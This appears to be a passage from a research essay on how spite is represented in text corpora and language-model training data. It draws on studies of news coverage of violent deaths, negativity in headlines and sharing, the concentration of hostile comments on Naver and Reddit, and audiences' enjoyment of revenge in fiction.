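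A model can also describe frequencies accurately but fail to reproduce them. *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (2026) tested how well a model matched five target distributions, measuring error from 0 (a perfect match) to 1 (no overlap). The model's average error was 0.03 when it described a distribution in one reply. When it gave one example at a time, the error was 0.43 to 0.52, even when the prompt pointed out the bias or told the model to reason step by step. *Benchmarking Distributional Alignment of Large Language Models* (2024) found a similar gap for public opinion, where some models stated the spread of people's views more accurately than they simulated it.

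A model that correctly answers that spite is rare may therefore still write about it often. Models can also write less malice than reporting bias might lead one to expect, and the stories of today's assistants are usually mild. In *AI-generated stories favour stability over change*, Rettberg and Wigers (2025) had OpenAI's gpt-4o-mini write 11,800 stories for 236 countries. In most of them, someone living in or returning to a small town resolves a minor conflict by reconnecting with tradition and organizing community events. *Evaluating LLM Story Generation through Large-scale Network Analysis of Social Structures* (2025) found that characters in model-written science fiction get along better than those in human-written stories. According to *Narrative Theory-Driven LLM Methods for Automatic Story Generation and Understanding* (2026), a survey of the field, model-written stories are also more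 uniformly pleasant and less intense.

The training that turns a model into an assistant may explain much of this. Hamilton and Mimno (2026), in *Elias in the Lighthouse, Again?*, collected 20,000 stories from four current models and found that 88.3% contained at least one of 11 words, including "Elias", "lighthouse" and "clockmaker". These words are rare in published literature and in the text that models first learn from, but they do occur in preference data, the examples of better and worse answers that developers use in later training. Lighthouse stories are uncommon even there, so a small amount of later data seems to have affected the models' stories more than a vast amount of earlier text.

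An assistant's stories are therefore as poor a measure of the spite in its training text as its explanations of the whistleblowing employee's motives were. Stories from a model with no later training would be a better measure, but they would reflect how often writers describe spite. Estimating how often people act on it would still require the missing reporting weight.

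## Headline experiments: how readers select for bad news

Reporting bias starts with what people find worth mentioning. In news, editors also choose which events to cover and how to word the headlines, and readers choose what to open and share. News makes up about 9% of the Common Crawl sample that Wettig and colleagues classified, so a strong preference for bad news could noticeably affect how much spite a corpus contains.

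Covering an event adds pages about it to a corpus, while rewording a headline changes a few words on a page that would exist anyway. A click adds no text, because a crawler collects the same page however many people read it. Sharing an article adds at most a short post, and only if the crawler can read the platform. But editors can also learn from clicks and shares what readers want, which can change what they publish next.

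### What editors cover

Coverage is easiest to check for causes of death, because officials count the deaths. Our World in Data's *Does the news reflect what we die from?* (2025) compares deaths from 15 causes in the United States in 2023 with articles about those causes in the New York Times, the Washington Post and Fox News. Heart disease and cancer caused 56% of these deaths but received 7% of the coverage, while homicide and terrorism received more than half. In the New York Times, homicide's share of the articles was 43 times its share of the deaths, and terrorism's was over 18,000 times. Our World in Data counted only articles that mentioned a cause several times, which excludes most passing references.

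The terrorism figure is unreliable because it is based on 16 American deaths, while the articles could be about attacks anywhere. The homicide figure is more reliable and is close to the weight of 44 for murder derived from Shwartz and Choi's counts, though that estimate was so rough that the match is only weak evidence.

A ratio of shares understates the overrepresentation ratio, which compares odds. Homicides made up less than 1% of the deaths. If they made up 0.9%, for example, they received about 39% of the coverage, and the odds that an article was about homicide were about 70 times the odds that a death was a homicide.

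Isch's *Death in the news* made a similar comparison for several major American publishers from 1999 to 2020. They published one article for every three homicides and one for every 323 deaths from heart disease, so a homicide received about 108 times as much coverage as a death from heart disease. Changes in the number of deaths accounted for only about 2% of the changes in coverage. News text is therefore a poor guide to whether violence is rising or falling, and so are people's impressions. According to the Pew Research Center (2024), the violent crime rate fell by nearly half after 1993, but in 23 of 27 Gallup surveys over that period, at least 60% of Americans said crime had risen in the past year.

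Crime news is the kind of news closest to spite, because most crimes have a victim whom somebody chose to harm. O'Hear (2020), in *Violent Crime And Media Coverage In One City*, compared a year of crime stories from a daily newspaper and a news website in a mid-sized city with actual crime rates. Both outlets overrepresented violent crime, and within violent crime they overrepresented homicide. Homicides made up 61% of the coverage in one outlet and 27% in the other. The three national outlets were much more alike, so local news may vary more in how much it exaggerates violence.

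By contrast, *Source Variety, Event Frequency, and Context in Newspaper Crime Reporting* (Dailey and Wenger, 2016) studied six American newspapers for a month and found that they greatly underreported nonviolent crime. The Detroit Free Press, for example, printed 36 stories about violent crime and 14 about property crime. Vandalism, the crime most like burning a stranger's money, falls into the underreported category.

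Dailey and Wenger also found that the police were the most common source in crime stories and often the only one. After an arrest, the police may describe the act but not the motive, so even a report of a spiteful crime may not mention the spite.

People who post without an editor make similar choices. *Crime and its fear in social media* (Prieto Curiel, Cresci and colleagues, 2020) analyzed tweets from Spanish-speaking countries in Latin America and found that about 15 in every 1,000 concerned crime or the fear of it. Violent and sexual crimes were heavily overrepresented in these tweets, as they are in newspapers, and the tweets reflected the level of fear better than the level of crime.

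### How editors word it

Once an editor has chosen a story, a randomized trial can isolate the effect of the headline. Upworthy, an American website known for headlines that provoked curiosity, ran tens of thousands of such trials between 2013 and 2015. Each visitor to its homepage saw one of several headlines for the same story, chosen at random, and the site recorded whether they clicked.

In *Negativity drives online news consumption*, Robertson, Pröllochs and colleagues (2023) analyzed 22,743 of these trials, with about 105,000 variants and 5.7 million clicks. Many of the trials tested pictures with only one headline, so the main estimates use only the 12,448 that compared different headlines. The researchers used a standard dictionary to count positive and negative words. In a headline of average length (about 15 words), each negative word raised the click-through rate by 2.3%, and each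 positive word lowered it by 1.0%.

These effects are small. The average headline drew 139 clicks per 10,000 displays, and one more negative word would have added about three. Other differences in wording could matter much more. In one trial, all four headlines contained a negative word, but their click-through rates still ranged from 0.66% to 1.10%.

Robertson and colleagues also used a second dictionary to count words linked to particular emotions. The table shows how the odds of a click changed when the proportion of these words in a headline rose by one standard deviation, a measure of the typical variation between headlines.

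| Type of word | Change in the odds of a click |
|---|---|
| Negative (all) | +1.5% |
| Positive (all) | −0.8% |
| Sadness | +0.7% |
| Joy | −0.9% |
| Fear | −0.7% |
| Anger | No significant effect |

The researchers had expected anger and fear to attract clicks, as sadness did. The result for anger matters most here because anger is the closest of these emotions to a wish for revenge. The 99% confidence interval for the effect of angry words on clicks runs from −0.3% to +0.2%, so any effect was tiny. In an unplanned analysis, combinations of emotions such as outrage were associated with more clicks, but this evidence is weaker because the researchers tested 24 such combinations.

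Gligorić, Lifchits and colleagues (2023) reached a similar conclusion about negative words by another method. In *Linguistic effects on news headline success*, they formed 24,333 pairs of Upworthy headlines with the same story and picture, and tested which features predicted the winner. If only one headline in an otherwise similar pair contained a negative word, that headline had about a 54.5% chance of winning, by their model's estimate. Words such as "I" and "she" helped slightly more than negative words did.

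Gligorić and colleagues found that headlines with positive words did slightly worse, but the effect was not statistically significant, whereas Robertson and colleagues found a small but clear disadvantage. Their methods probably explain the different results. Gligorić and colleagues recorded only whether a headline contained any positive words and which headline won, while Robertson and colleagues used the proportion of positive words and the number of clicks, which makes small effects easier to detect.

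Both teams had committed to their hypotheses and methods before they saw most of the data, so they could not pick whichever analysis gave the most striking result. Matias (2024), one of the researchers who published the archive, later reported that 22% of the trials may not have assigned headlines at random, probably because a server stored one version of the page and showed it to everyone for a while. Both teams' results barely changed when they left out the doubtful trials.

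The trials also allow a rough estimate of how much such testing changes the text. In 30.9% of Gligorić and colleagues' pairs, only one of the two headlines contained a negative word. An editor who chose at random would pick the negative headline in half of those pairs, while an editor who always published the winner would pick it in about 54.5%. Compared with choosing at random, always publishing the winner would raise the share of all published headlines with a negative word by only about 1.4 percentage points, and the articles would stay the same. Gligorić and colleagues also suggest that the short format of a headline may itself favor negativity, in which case the effect may not extend to longer text.

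### What readers react to and share

Bad news also attracts people outside Upworthy's audience. Soroka, Fournier and Nir (2019), in *Cross-national evidence of a negativity bias in psychophysiological reactions to news*, showed real video news to people in 17 countries on six continents and measured their bodily reactions. On average, negative stories produced stronger reactions. The University of Michigan's *News consumers differ widely in their preferences for negative or positive content* describes these as higher skin conductance and more variable heart rates, but reports that the difference was not statistically significant in every country and varied greatly between individuals. Such a widespread preference can affect a corpus indirectly, by giving editors in many languages a similar reason to publish bad news.

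Sharing is a more public act than clicking, and negativity seems to matter more for it. Watson, van der Linden and colleagues (2024), in *Negative online news articles are shared more to social media*, examined 95,282 articles from the Daily Mail, the Guardian, the New York Times and the New York Post. They then counted the Facebook posts and tweets that linked to each one. After adjusting for other features of the articles, they estimated that negative articles received 91% more posts:

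| Measure of sharing | Extra shares for negative articles |
|---|---|
| Facebook and Twitter combined | 91% |
| Facebook posts | 98% |
| Tweets | 34% |
| Tweets and retweets | 61% |

These percentages compare different stories, so they are not comparable with the 2.3% from Upworthy, which is the effect of a single word when the story stays the same. A negative article may report a more important event, and readers might have shared it just as widely if its tone had been neutral. The researchers tried to remove such differences statistically, but they did not assign the articles' tone at random.

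Earlier studies of sharing also disagree. In their literature review, Watson, van der Linden and colleagues describe a Dutch study in which positivity predicted sharing better than negativity did, and a second study in which positive New York Times articles were more likely to make the newspaper's most-emailed list. Their own results for sports articles were mixed. The 91% is therefore a poor guide to other kinds of text.

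Hostility toward political opponents is closer to spite than general negativity is, because it can include malice toward outsiders. Watson, van der Linden and colleagues found that negativity increased sharing more for political articles about the side a newspaper opposes than for those about the side it favors. This pattern appeared in seven of the eight combinations of newspaper and platform and was statistically significant in five. They also cite earlier research by Rathje, Van Bavel and van der Linden, in which references to political opponents predicted how often people reposted a message, often better than negative language did.

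Someone who shares an article about an opponent's disgrace may be gloating, warning others, or criticizing a policy, and share counts do not distinguish these motives. If the person is gloating, the spite they voice is in the few words they add to the link, and the article itself may contain none.

### How attention becomes text

The effect of attention on a corpus depends on how strongly publishers respond to it. Suppose that 10% of a newspaper's stories are negative, that these are shared 91% more than other stories, and that each year the editors match their mix of stories to the previous year's mix of shares. Negative stories would make up 17.5% of the paper after one year and 29% after two. If they were shared only 2.3% more, they would make up 10.4% after two years. Real editors also have to cover elections, sport and the weather, so the first case exaggerates how much readers' preference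 for negative stories could change what they publish.

Our World in Data argues that news organizations and the public are caught in a feedback loop, because publishers need attention and dramatic stories attract it. *How should we approach negative news in the media?*, a research overview, reports that headlines appear to have become more negative over time. Neither source shows how much of this change comes from clicks and shares, since events and editors' tastes also change.

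Readers can also change a story by retelling it. *‘A fiction author can do anything, we’re bound by the facts’*, an article on storytelling in science, describes an experiment in which ambiguous events became negative as people passed stories along a chain. If people retell stories the same way online, damage that a neighbor did to a hedge by accident could be described as deliberate. Unlike a click, each retelling produces new text, so it could add descriptions of spite even when the original act wasn't spiteful.

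### Positive words, negative news and spite

Gligorić and colleagues cite Dodds and colleagues (2015), who found that positive words outnumber negative ones across large and varied collections of text. The pattern held even in Upworthy headlines, where 2.83% of words were positive and 2.62% were negative.

Positive words can be more common than negative ones even though readers prefer bad news, because that preference is about how readers respond to each additional word, not how common the words are. If we weight Upworthy's words by the clicks they attracted, the positive share falls to about 2.80% and the negative share rises to about 2.68%, so positive words are still more common. The news can also favor terrible events and still, like other writing, use many words such as "good", "well" and "better". Some words counted as positive don't describe anything pleasant. For example, "pretty",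 one of the most common on Upworthy, often means "fairly".

The balance of positive and negative words is therefore weak evidence about spite. An invented gloating post, "Best day ever, I laughed so hard when he lost the house", has more positive words than negative ones, while a sympathetic account of an earthquake has more negative words.

Negative news also covers much more than spite. It includes floods, recessions, disease and honest mistakes, and the most common negative words in the Upworthy headlines were "wrong", "bad" and "awful". Readers could prefer such words without preferring stories about malice. Researchers could measure how much malice itself attracts readers by finding trials in Upworthy's archive where one headline attributed an act to a wish to hurt someone and another described the same act without a motive, then comparing the clicks. However, Upworthy branded itself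 as positive, so it may have run few such trials.

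## Comment sections: how a few users write much of the hostility

Readers often comment under a pseudonym, so comment sections and forums are a likely place for people to voice spite, not just describe it. Many readers never comment, and most commenters write little, so the text mainly reflects the people who write the most.

### Heavy and light commenters on Naver News

Kim and Noh (2026), in *Disproportionate Voices*, studied 260 million comments that 6.2 million users posted between 2008 and 2020 on Naver News, South Korea's largest news platform. The comments came from each day's most-read articles. To measure how unequally people took part, Kim and Noh used two indexes that economists apply to incomes. The Gini index compares every pair of users:

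$$G = \frac{\sum_i \sum_j |x_i - x_j|}{2n^2\bar{x}}$$

Here $x_i$ is the number of comments by user *i*, *n* is the number of users and $\bar{x}$ is the average number of comments. The index is 0 if everyone writes the same amount and close to 1 if one person in a large group writes everything. For four users who write 1, 1, 1 and 7 comments, it is 0.45.

The Palma index is the share of comments written by the most active 10% of users, divided by the share written by the least active 40%. It would be 0.25 if everyone wrote the same number of comments. Unlike the Gini index, it shows whether the inequality comes from the most active users.

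On average, the most active 10% of commenters in a month wrote 50.11% of the comments and the least active 40% wrote 14.99%, a ratio (the Palma index) of about 3.3. The gap was widest in political news and grew with an article's popularity.

Over the whole period the inequality was much greater, because many heavy commenters kept commenting heavily. About 64% of those in the top 10% in one month were still there the next, and 13% stayed there for a full year. Kim and Noh measured hostility in a random 1% of each group's comments, and the sizes of those samples imply that the top 1% of users, about 62,000 people with more than 2,000 comments each, wrote roughly half of all the comments. The bottom 40% wrote about 1%.

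A classifier then sorted the sampled comments into civil, uncivil (profanity and personal attacks) and hateful (attacks on a social group).

| Commenters | Civil | Uncivil | Hateful |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top 1% | 40.0% | 44.8% | 15.2% |
| Next 9% | 44.2% | 44.2% | 11.6% |
| Bottom 40% | 61.0% | 33.2% | 5.8% |

Heavy commenters were more hostile, but they wrote much of the hostility mainly because they commented so often. The most active 1% wrote 67% of the uncivil comments and 73% of the hateful ones in these samples, which leave out the middle half of users. If that middle half was at least as hostile as the least active 40% and no more hostile than the 9% just below the top 1%, the top 1% wrote about 53% to 57% of all hostile comments. They wrote about 51% of all comments, so their share of the hostile ones would have been nearly as large if they had been no more hostile than other users.

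Kim and Noh also asked why hostility rises and falls. Within a given news section, a doubling of the Palma index went with hostility about 3.9 percentage points higher. This might suggest that hostile heavy users were crowding out everyone else. To check, they split each month's change in hostility, $\Delta H$, into two parts:

$$\Delta H = \sum_g \Delta w_g\,\bar{p}_g + \sum_g \bar{w}_g\,\Delta p_g$$

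In this formula, $w_g$ is group *g*'s share of the comments, $p_g$ is the share of its comments that are hostile, and a bar marks the average of the two months. The first sum is the effect of changes in the mix of users, and the second is the effect of the same groups changing how they write. The second effect accounted for 99% to 100% of the typical monthly change in the overall share of hostile comments.

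The rates in the table help explain why the mix matters so little. The top 1% are hostile in 60% of their comments and the bottom 40% in 39%. If 1% of all comments shifted from the bottom 40% to the top 1%, overall hostility would rise by only 0.21 percentage points, whereas a one-point rise in every group's hostility would raise it by one point. Random error in the monthly rates also counts as behavior in this formula. Even so, the most likely explanation is that some outside event, such as a scandal or an election, makes people harsher and also brings out the heavy commenters.

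The data include only the most visible top-level comments, which may be harsher or milder than the rest, and leave out replies, where many quarrels continue. The classifier can also miss insults that Korean users disguise with abbreviations and wordplay, and it can flag neutral remarks about a social group. When Kim and Noh tried four other models, the hostile share ranged from 49% to 55% for the top 1% of commenters and from 30% to 37% for the bottom 40%. The gap between heavy and light commenters is therefore more trustworthy than the level of hostility in either group.

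### The 3% of Reddit accounts that wrote a third of the comments

Kumar, Hancock and colleagues (2022), in *Understanding Longitudinal Behaviors of Toxic Accounts on Reddit*, collected 18 months of comments from the discussion site Reddit and scored them with Perspective, a Google tool that rates how toxic a text is. The 3.1% of accounts that had posted at least one severely toxic comment wrote 33.3% of all comments.

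Fewer than 3% of these accounts' comments were toxic, and the rest were ordinary conversation. Across the whole site, 0.8% of comments were toxic.

The two percentages show how much more these accounts wrote than others:

$$\frac{33.3 \div 3.1}{66.7 \div 96.9} \approx 15.6$$

The average account in the toxic group wrote between 15 and 16 times as much as the average account outside it. Some of this difference comes from how the group is defined. Suppose every comment had the same one-in-1,000 chance of being severely toxic. Someone who wrote 10 comments would have a 1% chance of being in the toxic group, and someone who wrote 1,000 would have a 63% chance. The group would be full of prolific writers even though they were no more hostile than other people.

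The definition also guarantees that this small group wrote all of the toxic comments, because Kumar, Hancock and colleagues counted a comment as toxic only if its author had at some point written one that scored above 0.9 out of 1. They had good reason to, since most of the lower-scoring comments they checked from other accounts were harmless. But the size of the group depends heavily on the cutoff. When Lee, Neumann and colleagues (2025) reanalyzed the data in *Americans overestimate how many social media users post harmful content*, lowering the cutoff from 0.9 to 0.8 raised the share of toxic accounts from 3.1% to 13.9%, and lowering it to 0.5 raised the share to 33.1%.

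Few of the 3.1% were dedicated abusers. Kumar, Hancock and colleagues sorted about half of them into three types by how often and how widely they were toxic. Occasional offenders made up 72% of the sorted accounts and wrote about 70% of the toxic comments. Serial offenders made up 4% and wrote 3%. A typical serial offender was toxic in 18% of comments but posted only 25 comments in the period, compared with 521 for a typical occasional offender.

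Most people overestimate how many users write toxic comments. Lee and colleagues surveyed 1,090 Americans, who guessed on average that about 43% of Reddit users had posted severely toxic comments. Some participants were asked to pick out the toxic comments from a set of 20. They did so accurately but still guessed far too high, so they had not misunderstood the term. Participants also guessed that toxic accounts wrote about 40% of all content, which is close to the true 33%. Anyone who reads a corpus and concludes that spiteful people are common could likewise be overestimating how many people wrote the hostile text.

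### Older evidence from Wikipedia and Reddit

Earlier studies also found that small groups wrote a good deal of the hostility, but their details suggest it was less concentrated than this implies. In *Ex Machina*, Wulczyn, Thain and Dixon (2016) trained a classifier on human ratings and used it to find personal attacks on Wikipedia's discussion pages. In 2015, 34 users wrote almost 9% of the attacks. But almost 80% came from more than 9,000 users who wrote fewer than five each, and Wulczyn and colleagues concluded that a few malicious users were not responsible for most attacks.

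Attacks in Wikipedia comments also came in clusters. Comments just before or after an attack were attacks 15.6% of the time, compared with 0.7% for comments next to a non-attack. Retaliation could explain this pattern, but so could one angry person posting twice.

In *Community Interaction and Conflict on the Web*, Kumar, Hamilton and colleagues (2018) looked for cases where a post in one subreddit criticized and linked to a post in another, and members of the first subreddit then commented there. They found 1,809 such conflicts over 40 months, and fewer than 1% of communities started 74% of them. That figure is for communities, some of which have a great many members, although Lee and colleagues cite it as an example of a small group of users producing most of the harm. The users who posted the links were highly active, much more so than those who followed the links to join in.

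These conflicts are rarely one-sided. *Extracting Inter-community Conflicts in Reddit* (2018), which identified conflicts in a different way, reports that 77.2% were reciprocated.

*Persistent interaction patterns across social media platforms and over time* (Avalle, Di Marco and colleagues, 2024), the broadest comparison, scored about 500 million comments from eight platforms, going back to the Usenet discussion groups of 1989. Most active users had written at least one toxic comment, which suggests that mild hostility is common, but extremely toxic users made up only between one in 10,000 and one in 1,000. Longer conversations were more toxic on nearly every platform.

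This seems to contradict the 3.1% from Reddit, but Avalle and colleagues used a lower cutoff, a broader measure of toxicity and, for this result, only active users. Severe hostility can be the work of a few while ordinary rudeness is the work of many. The choice of measure also has a very large effect on how much hostility a study finds:

| Study | Text | What counts as hostile | Share of comments |
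|---|---|---|---|
| Wulczyn and colleagues | Wikipedia discussions, 2015 | Personal attacks | 0.8% |
| Kumar, Hancock and colleagues | Reddit, 2020–2021 | Severe toxicity | 0.8% |
| Avalle and colleagues | Eight platforms, by topic | Toxicity score above 0.6 | 1% to 19% |
| Kim and Noh | Naver News, by group of users | Uncivil or hateful language | 39% to 60% |

Toxicity also varies by subject. Avalle and colleagues found that on Reddit, 1% of comments about science and 9% of comments about news were toxic. A corpus could therefore contain very different amounts of hostility depending on which forums a crawler reached.

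### Hostility without spite, and spite without hostility

These measures don't show whether the writer wanted anyone to be worse off. Perspective defines a toxic comment by its tone and effect: the comment is so rude or unreasonable that other people may well abandon the conversation.

Kumar, Hancock and colleagues sorted a sample of 500 toxic comments by hand. They found that 63.4% were insults, 14.2% were attacks on a political, racial or other group identity, 12.0% were demands that someone leave, and 5.5% were threats of violence. Threats come closest to a stated wish to harm. If 5.5% of toxic comments are threats and 0.8% of all comments are toxic, about one comment in 2,300 is a threat. Even a threat may be meant to frighten someone into silence, which would make the harm a means to an end.

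Anger at wrongdoing produces much hostility. After a police officer murdered George Floyd in May 2020, the share of Reddit comments that were toxic rose from 0.7% to 0.9%. Much of that anger may have been a demand for justice. But outrage can turn into spite. In one case, 74 accounts attacked a user who doubted Covid vaccines, and some wished for the user's death. If they meant it, this is voiced spite, though they probably thought they were defending others.

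Classifiers also mistake jokes and local customs for hostility. One spike in toxic comments on Reddit came from an automated campaign mocking a bot that encouraged kinder language. Kumar, Hancock and colleagues had to exclude adult subreddits because consensual sexual remarks there scored as toxic. According to research reviewed in *From toxicity to conformity*, players in gaming communities may regard toxic behavior as normal. An insult between teammates may therefore carry little ill will.

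Group loyalty is harder to separate from spite. *Impulsivity, internalizing symptoms, and online group behavior as determinants of online hate* lists group identification and impulsiveness among the explanations researchers have proposed for online hostility. A loyal member might insult outsiders because he wants them to suffer or because he wants his own side's approval, and the insult could be the same in both cases.

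Toxicity classifiers also miss spite that is politely worded. An invented example is the post "I knew they had moved the deadline. I let her find out on the day, and it made my week." A classifier would probably not flag it, because it contains no insult, threat or profanity. Hostile text includes much that isn't spiteful and leaves out some that is, so the share of a corpus that is hostile could be larger or smaller than the share that voices spite.

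### Whether hostile commenters are hostile offline

Surveys suggest that the internet mostly does not make ordinary people hostile, so comments are some evidence of how the people who write them behave elsewhere. Bor, Marie and colleagues (2026), in *Social media users experience more political hostility*, surveyed 15,202 people in 30 countries about political discussions. In every country, people who were hostile online were also hostile face to face. Someone one standard deviation above average in offline hostility was, on average, about 0.77 standard deviations above average online.

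*The Psychology of Online Political Hostility* (Bor and Petersen, 2021) reached a similar result earlier. The research surveyed more than 8,000 Americans and Danes, and those who were hostile online reported being just as hostile in person, according to Aarhus University's *The internet does not turn people into trolls*.

These surveys relied on people's descriptions of their own behavior, and someone who readily admits to one kind of hostility may readily admit to the other. Rasmussen, Bor and Petersen avoided this problem in *The offline roots of online hostility* by linking Danish users' tweets to administrative data. According to a summary by Bor and colleagues, people with more hostile tweets had more criminal verdicts.

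Rasmussen and Petersen (2023), in *The event-driven nature of online political hostility*, found that offline events drove every major shift in political hostility on American Twitter during the 2020 election year. Divisive events also drew in users not previously disposed to hostility. Stable differences between people do not explain when hostility rises. This fits the Naver results, where monthly changes came almost entirely from how people wrote rather than who was writing.

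Some online hostility may come from a desire for status rather than spite. In all 30 countries surveyed, people who were willing to take risks for status were more hostile online. Someone who humiliates an opponent to impress an audience may not want the harm for its own sake. People in less democratic and more unequal countries also reported encountering more hostility. Similarly, students punished cooperators more in countries with a weak rule of law. Competition for status might contribute to both patterns.

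*Political engagement and online political hostility among American X/Twitter users* (Rasmussen, Osmundsen and Petersen, 2026) linked survey answers to more than nine million posts. Users with more political interest and knowledge were more hostile, and hostile users posted more often and had more followers. The hostility score depends on how close a post's words are to "political" and "hate", so it may partly reflect how much someone writes about political conflict. Rasmussen and colleagues also cite earlier psychological research that traces the most severe online abuse to a small group with extreme traits, including sadism, but they did not measure sadism themselves.

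### How much a spiteful minority could write

Suppose that a share *m* of people is spiteful and that each of them writes *k* times as much as the average other person. Their share of the text is

$$\frac{mk}{mk + 1 - m}$$

The next table uses a result from Staněk and colleagues' experiment, in which 1.7% of students destroyed money in every situation offered. The last column assumes that 3% of what spiteful people write, an invented figure, expresses spite and that nobody else expresses any.

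| Output relative to others | Spiteful people's share of comments | Comments that voice spite |
|---|---|---|
| Half as much | 0.9% | 0.03% |
| The same | 1.7% | 0.05% |
| 5 times | 8.0% | 0.24% |
| 15.6 times (toxic Reddit accounts) | 21% | 0.64% |
| 100 times (roughly the top 1% on Naver) | 63% | 1.9% |

Spiteful comments from the same people could make up less than one in 3,000 comments or about one in 50, depending only on how much those people write. A laboratory rate of spite is therefore of little use for estimating how many comments voice it until somebody measures how much spiteful people write compared with others.

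The Reddit data don't establish how much spiteful people write, because no study shows that toxic accounts belong to the same kind of people as the spiteful students. The share of toxic accounts, 3.1%, is close to the 1.7% of students who were spiteful and within the experiment's margin of error, but it would have been 13.9% with a slightly lower cutoff. The behavior also differs, because the students' spite was unconditional, while more than 97% of the toxic accounts' comments were civil.

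Reddit's serial offenders match unconditional spite more closely, and they wrote very little, perhaps because moderators banned some of them. If spiteful people resemble these offenders, the upper rows of the table are more realistic. But on Naver, the heaviest commenters were also the most hostile, which supports the lower rows.

Researchers could answer the question by having people play a money-burning game and then, with their consent, reading what they post. Rasmussen and colleagues have already linked survey answers to posts for more than 2,500 Americans. If spiteful players were as rare as they were among the students, a sample of that size would contain only about 40, enough to estimate roughly how much they write.

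## Revenge plots: what fiction adds and what readers enjoy

Comment sections contain spite that real people felt, or at least wanted others to see, but fiction writers can invent as much spite as a plot needs. The amount of spite in fiction therefore depends less on how people behave than on what audiences enjoy. Revenge plots are useful to study because researchers have been investigating since the 1970s why people enjoy seeing a villain punished.

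### Why audiences enjoy a villain's punishment

The leading explanation is disposition theory, which Dolf Zillmann and colleagues developed in the 1970s and Arthur Raney later extended. Viewers come to like or dislike characters by judging their behavior, then hope that the ones they like will prosper and the ones they dislike will suffer. The more closely the ending matches these hopes, the more they enjoy the story.

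On its own, this suggests that viewers want a villain to suffer as much as possible. Raney and Bryant (2002), in *Moral Judgment and Crime Drama*, argue that viewers also compare the punishment with what they think the crime deserved. An invented formula shows why that matters. Let *E* be a viewer's enjoyment, *P* the severity of the punishment, *P*\* the severity the viewer thinks right, *d* the viewer's dislike of the villain, and *m* how much a mismatch bothers the viewer:

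$$E = dP - m\,|P - P^*|$$

Enjoyment peaks at the deserved punishment if *m* is larger than *d*, and keeps rising as the punishment gets harsher if *m* is smaller. Suppose *d* = 1 and the deserved punishment is 3. A viewer with *m* = 2 gets 3 units of enjoyment from a punishment of 3 but only 1 from a punishment of 5, while a viewer with *m* = 0.5 gets 3 units from the first and 4 from the second. Both viewers enjoy the villain's suffering, but the viewer with the lower *m* also enjoys suffering that they consider undeserved.

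Zillmann and Bryant looked for such a difference between age groups in 1975. They showed children a filmed fairy tale in which a bad prince locks his brother in a dungeon to take his half of the kingdom. The good prince escapes, and the film then had one of three endings:

- *Forgiving:* he shares the kingdom with his brother as before.
- *Proportionate:* he banishes his brother to the northern swamps.
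- *Harsh:* he has his brother bound and driven out of the kingdom on pain of death.

The harsher the ending was, the more four-year-olds enjoyed the film. Seven- and eight-year-olds enjoyed the proportionate ending most. But each condition had only ten children, so the experiment needed repeating.

Lewis (2012), in *Understanding Developmental Differences in the Appeal of Narratives*, repeated the study with 305 children aged four to ten and got a different result. The original film no longer existed, so he rebuilt the story as a narrated slideshow. Children under seven and children of seven and over both enjoyed the forgiving ending most. On a five-point scale, the older group rated it 0.66 points above the proportionate ending and 0.93 above the harsh one. For the younger group, the gaps were 0.65 and 0.68.

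These children disliked the bad prince, rating him 2.3 out of 5 for likability compared with 4.4 for the good prince, yet they preferred to see him forgiven. The simple version of disposition theory does not easily explain this. Raney and Bryant's version explains it better, because the older children thought the forgiving ending contained about the right amount of punishment.

Lewis then asked the children to picture the bad prince as a hairy boar and to rate the story again. Among the older children, the forgiving ending's rating dropped from about 4.5 to 3.1, making it the least enjoyable of the three. Making a villain monstrous may therefore make mercy less satisfying, even if the crime stays the same.

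Readers in a later experiment were less forgiving than the children in Lewis's study. Matthew Grizzard and colleagues had people read 15 short narratives, and they rated revenge as more enjoyable than forgiveness, according to Neuroscience News' *Revenge is more enjoyable than forgiveness; at least in stories*. They responded fastest when the punishment fit the offense and more slowly when it was too mild or too harsh. The results may differ because Lewis's villain was the hero's brother, which possibly made forgiveness more appealing.

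Raney and Bryant's own test suggests that a fitting punishment is only part of what makes a story enjoyable. They showed 71 people an eight-minute clip in which a basketball star attacks his coach and goes to prison for two years. Viewers enjoyed it more if they felt sorry for the coach and if they thought the player deserved his punishment, but the two factors together explained only 21% of the differences in enjoyment.

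### The villain, the avenger and the narrator

A revenge plot can contain spite in three places. The villain may harm someone out of spite, the avenger may retaliate out of spite, and the narrator may approve of or condemn either act. These can turn out very differently, as they do in Alexandre Dumas's *The Count of Monte Cristo* (1844–46).

Three men send the young sailor Edmond Dantès to prison for a crime he did not commit. Danglars envies his promotion, Fernand wants to marry his fiancée, and the prosecutor Villefort wants to protect his own career. All three stand to gain, so none of them is a clear case of spite, although Danglars's envy comes close. Similarly, the bad prince in Lewis's story voices spite when he tells his brother "I have hated you long and hard", but he also gains half a kingdom.

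The avenger is the more spiteful character. Dantès escapes after 14 years, finds a fortune and spends much of it on ruining the three men. He wants them to suffer and to know why. He does not need their money and is not trying to deter anyone.

For most of the novel, the narrator presents Dantès's revenge as justice. Late in the book, after Villefort's wife poisons herself and their young son, Dantès wonders whether he had the right to go so far, and he lets Danglars live. Developers often cut long documents into shorter pieces for training, so a model may encounter the passages that endorse revenge separately from the ones that question it.

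Audiences also tend to excuse the avenger. *The Role of Moral Disengagement* describes Raney's proposal that people can keep liking a character even when they disagree with some of the character's actions. Scriptwriters for professional wrestling take advantage of this. *The Spiral of Violence* (Lachlan, Tamborini and colleagues, 2009) found that the reprisal went beyond the provocation in most of the violent exchanges it analyzed. Wrestlers whom the audience was supposed to like did this too. The spite that writers present favorably is therefore more likely to be the hero's than the villain's.

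### How common revenge is in fiction

Nobody has counted how often revenge appears in a representative sample of fiction. The closest thing is Theme Ontology, a public database of themes in stories. Its page *the desire for vengeance theme* lists 452 stories in which a character seeks retribution for a perceived wrong, or 10.4% of the database's 4,336 stories. Vengeance is more than a minor theme in 317 of them, or 7.3% of the database.

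This collection leans toward certain genres. Sheridan (2019) introduced the first draft of the ontology and drew its themes largely from *Star Trek* episodes. The first ten stories on the vengeance page all come from Alfred Hitchcock's television series, where revenge is probably more common than in romantic comedy.

Comparing the 10% with real life requires a common unit. Suppose each story follows five characters for a week, or 35 character-days. The stories would then contain about one case of vengeance per 340 character-days. If each avenger in the Dutch survey took revenge five times in 35 years, the panel averaged about one act of revenge per 10,300 person-days, and revenge would be about 30 times as common in the stories as in life. With 50 acts per avenger, it would be only three times as common. The true ratio could be even lower, because the database includes characters who seek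 revenge without getting it.

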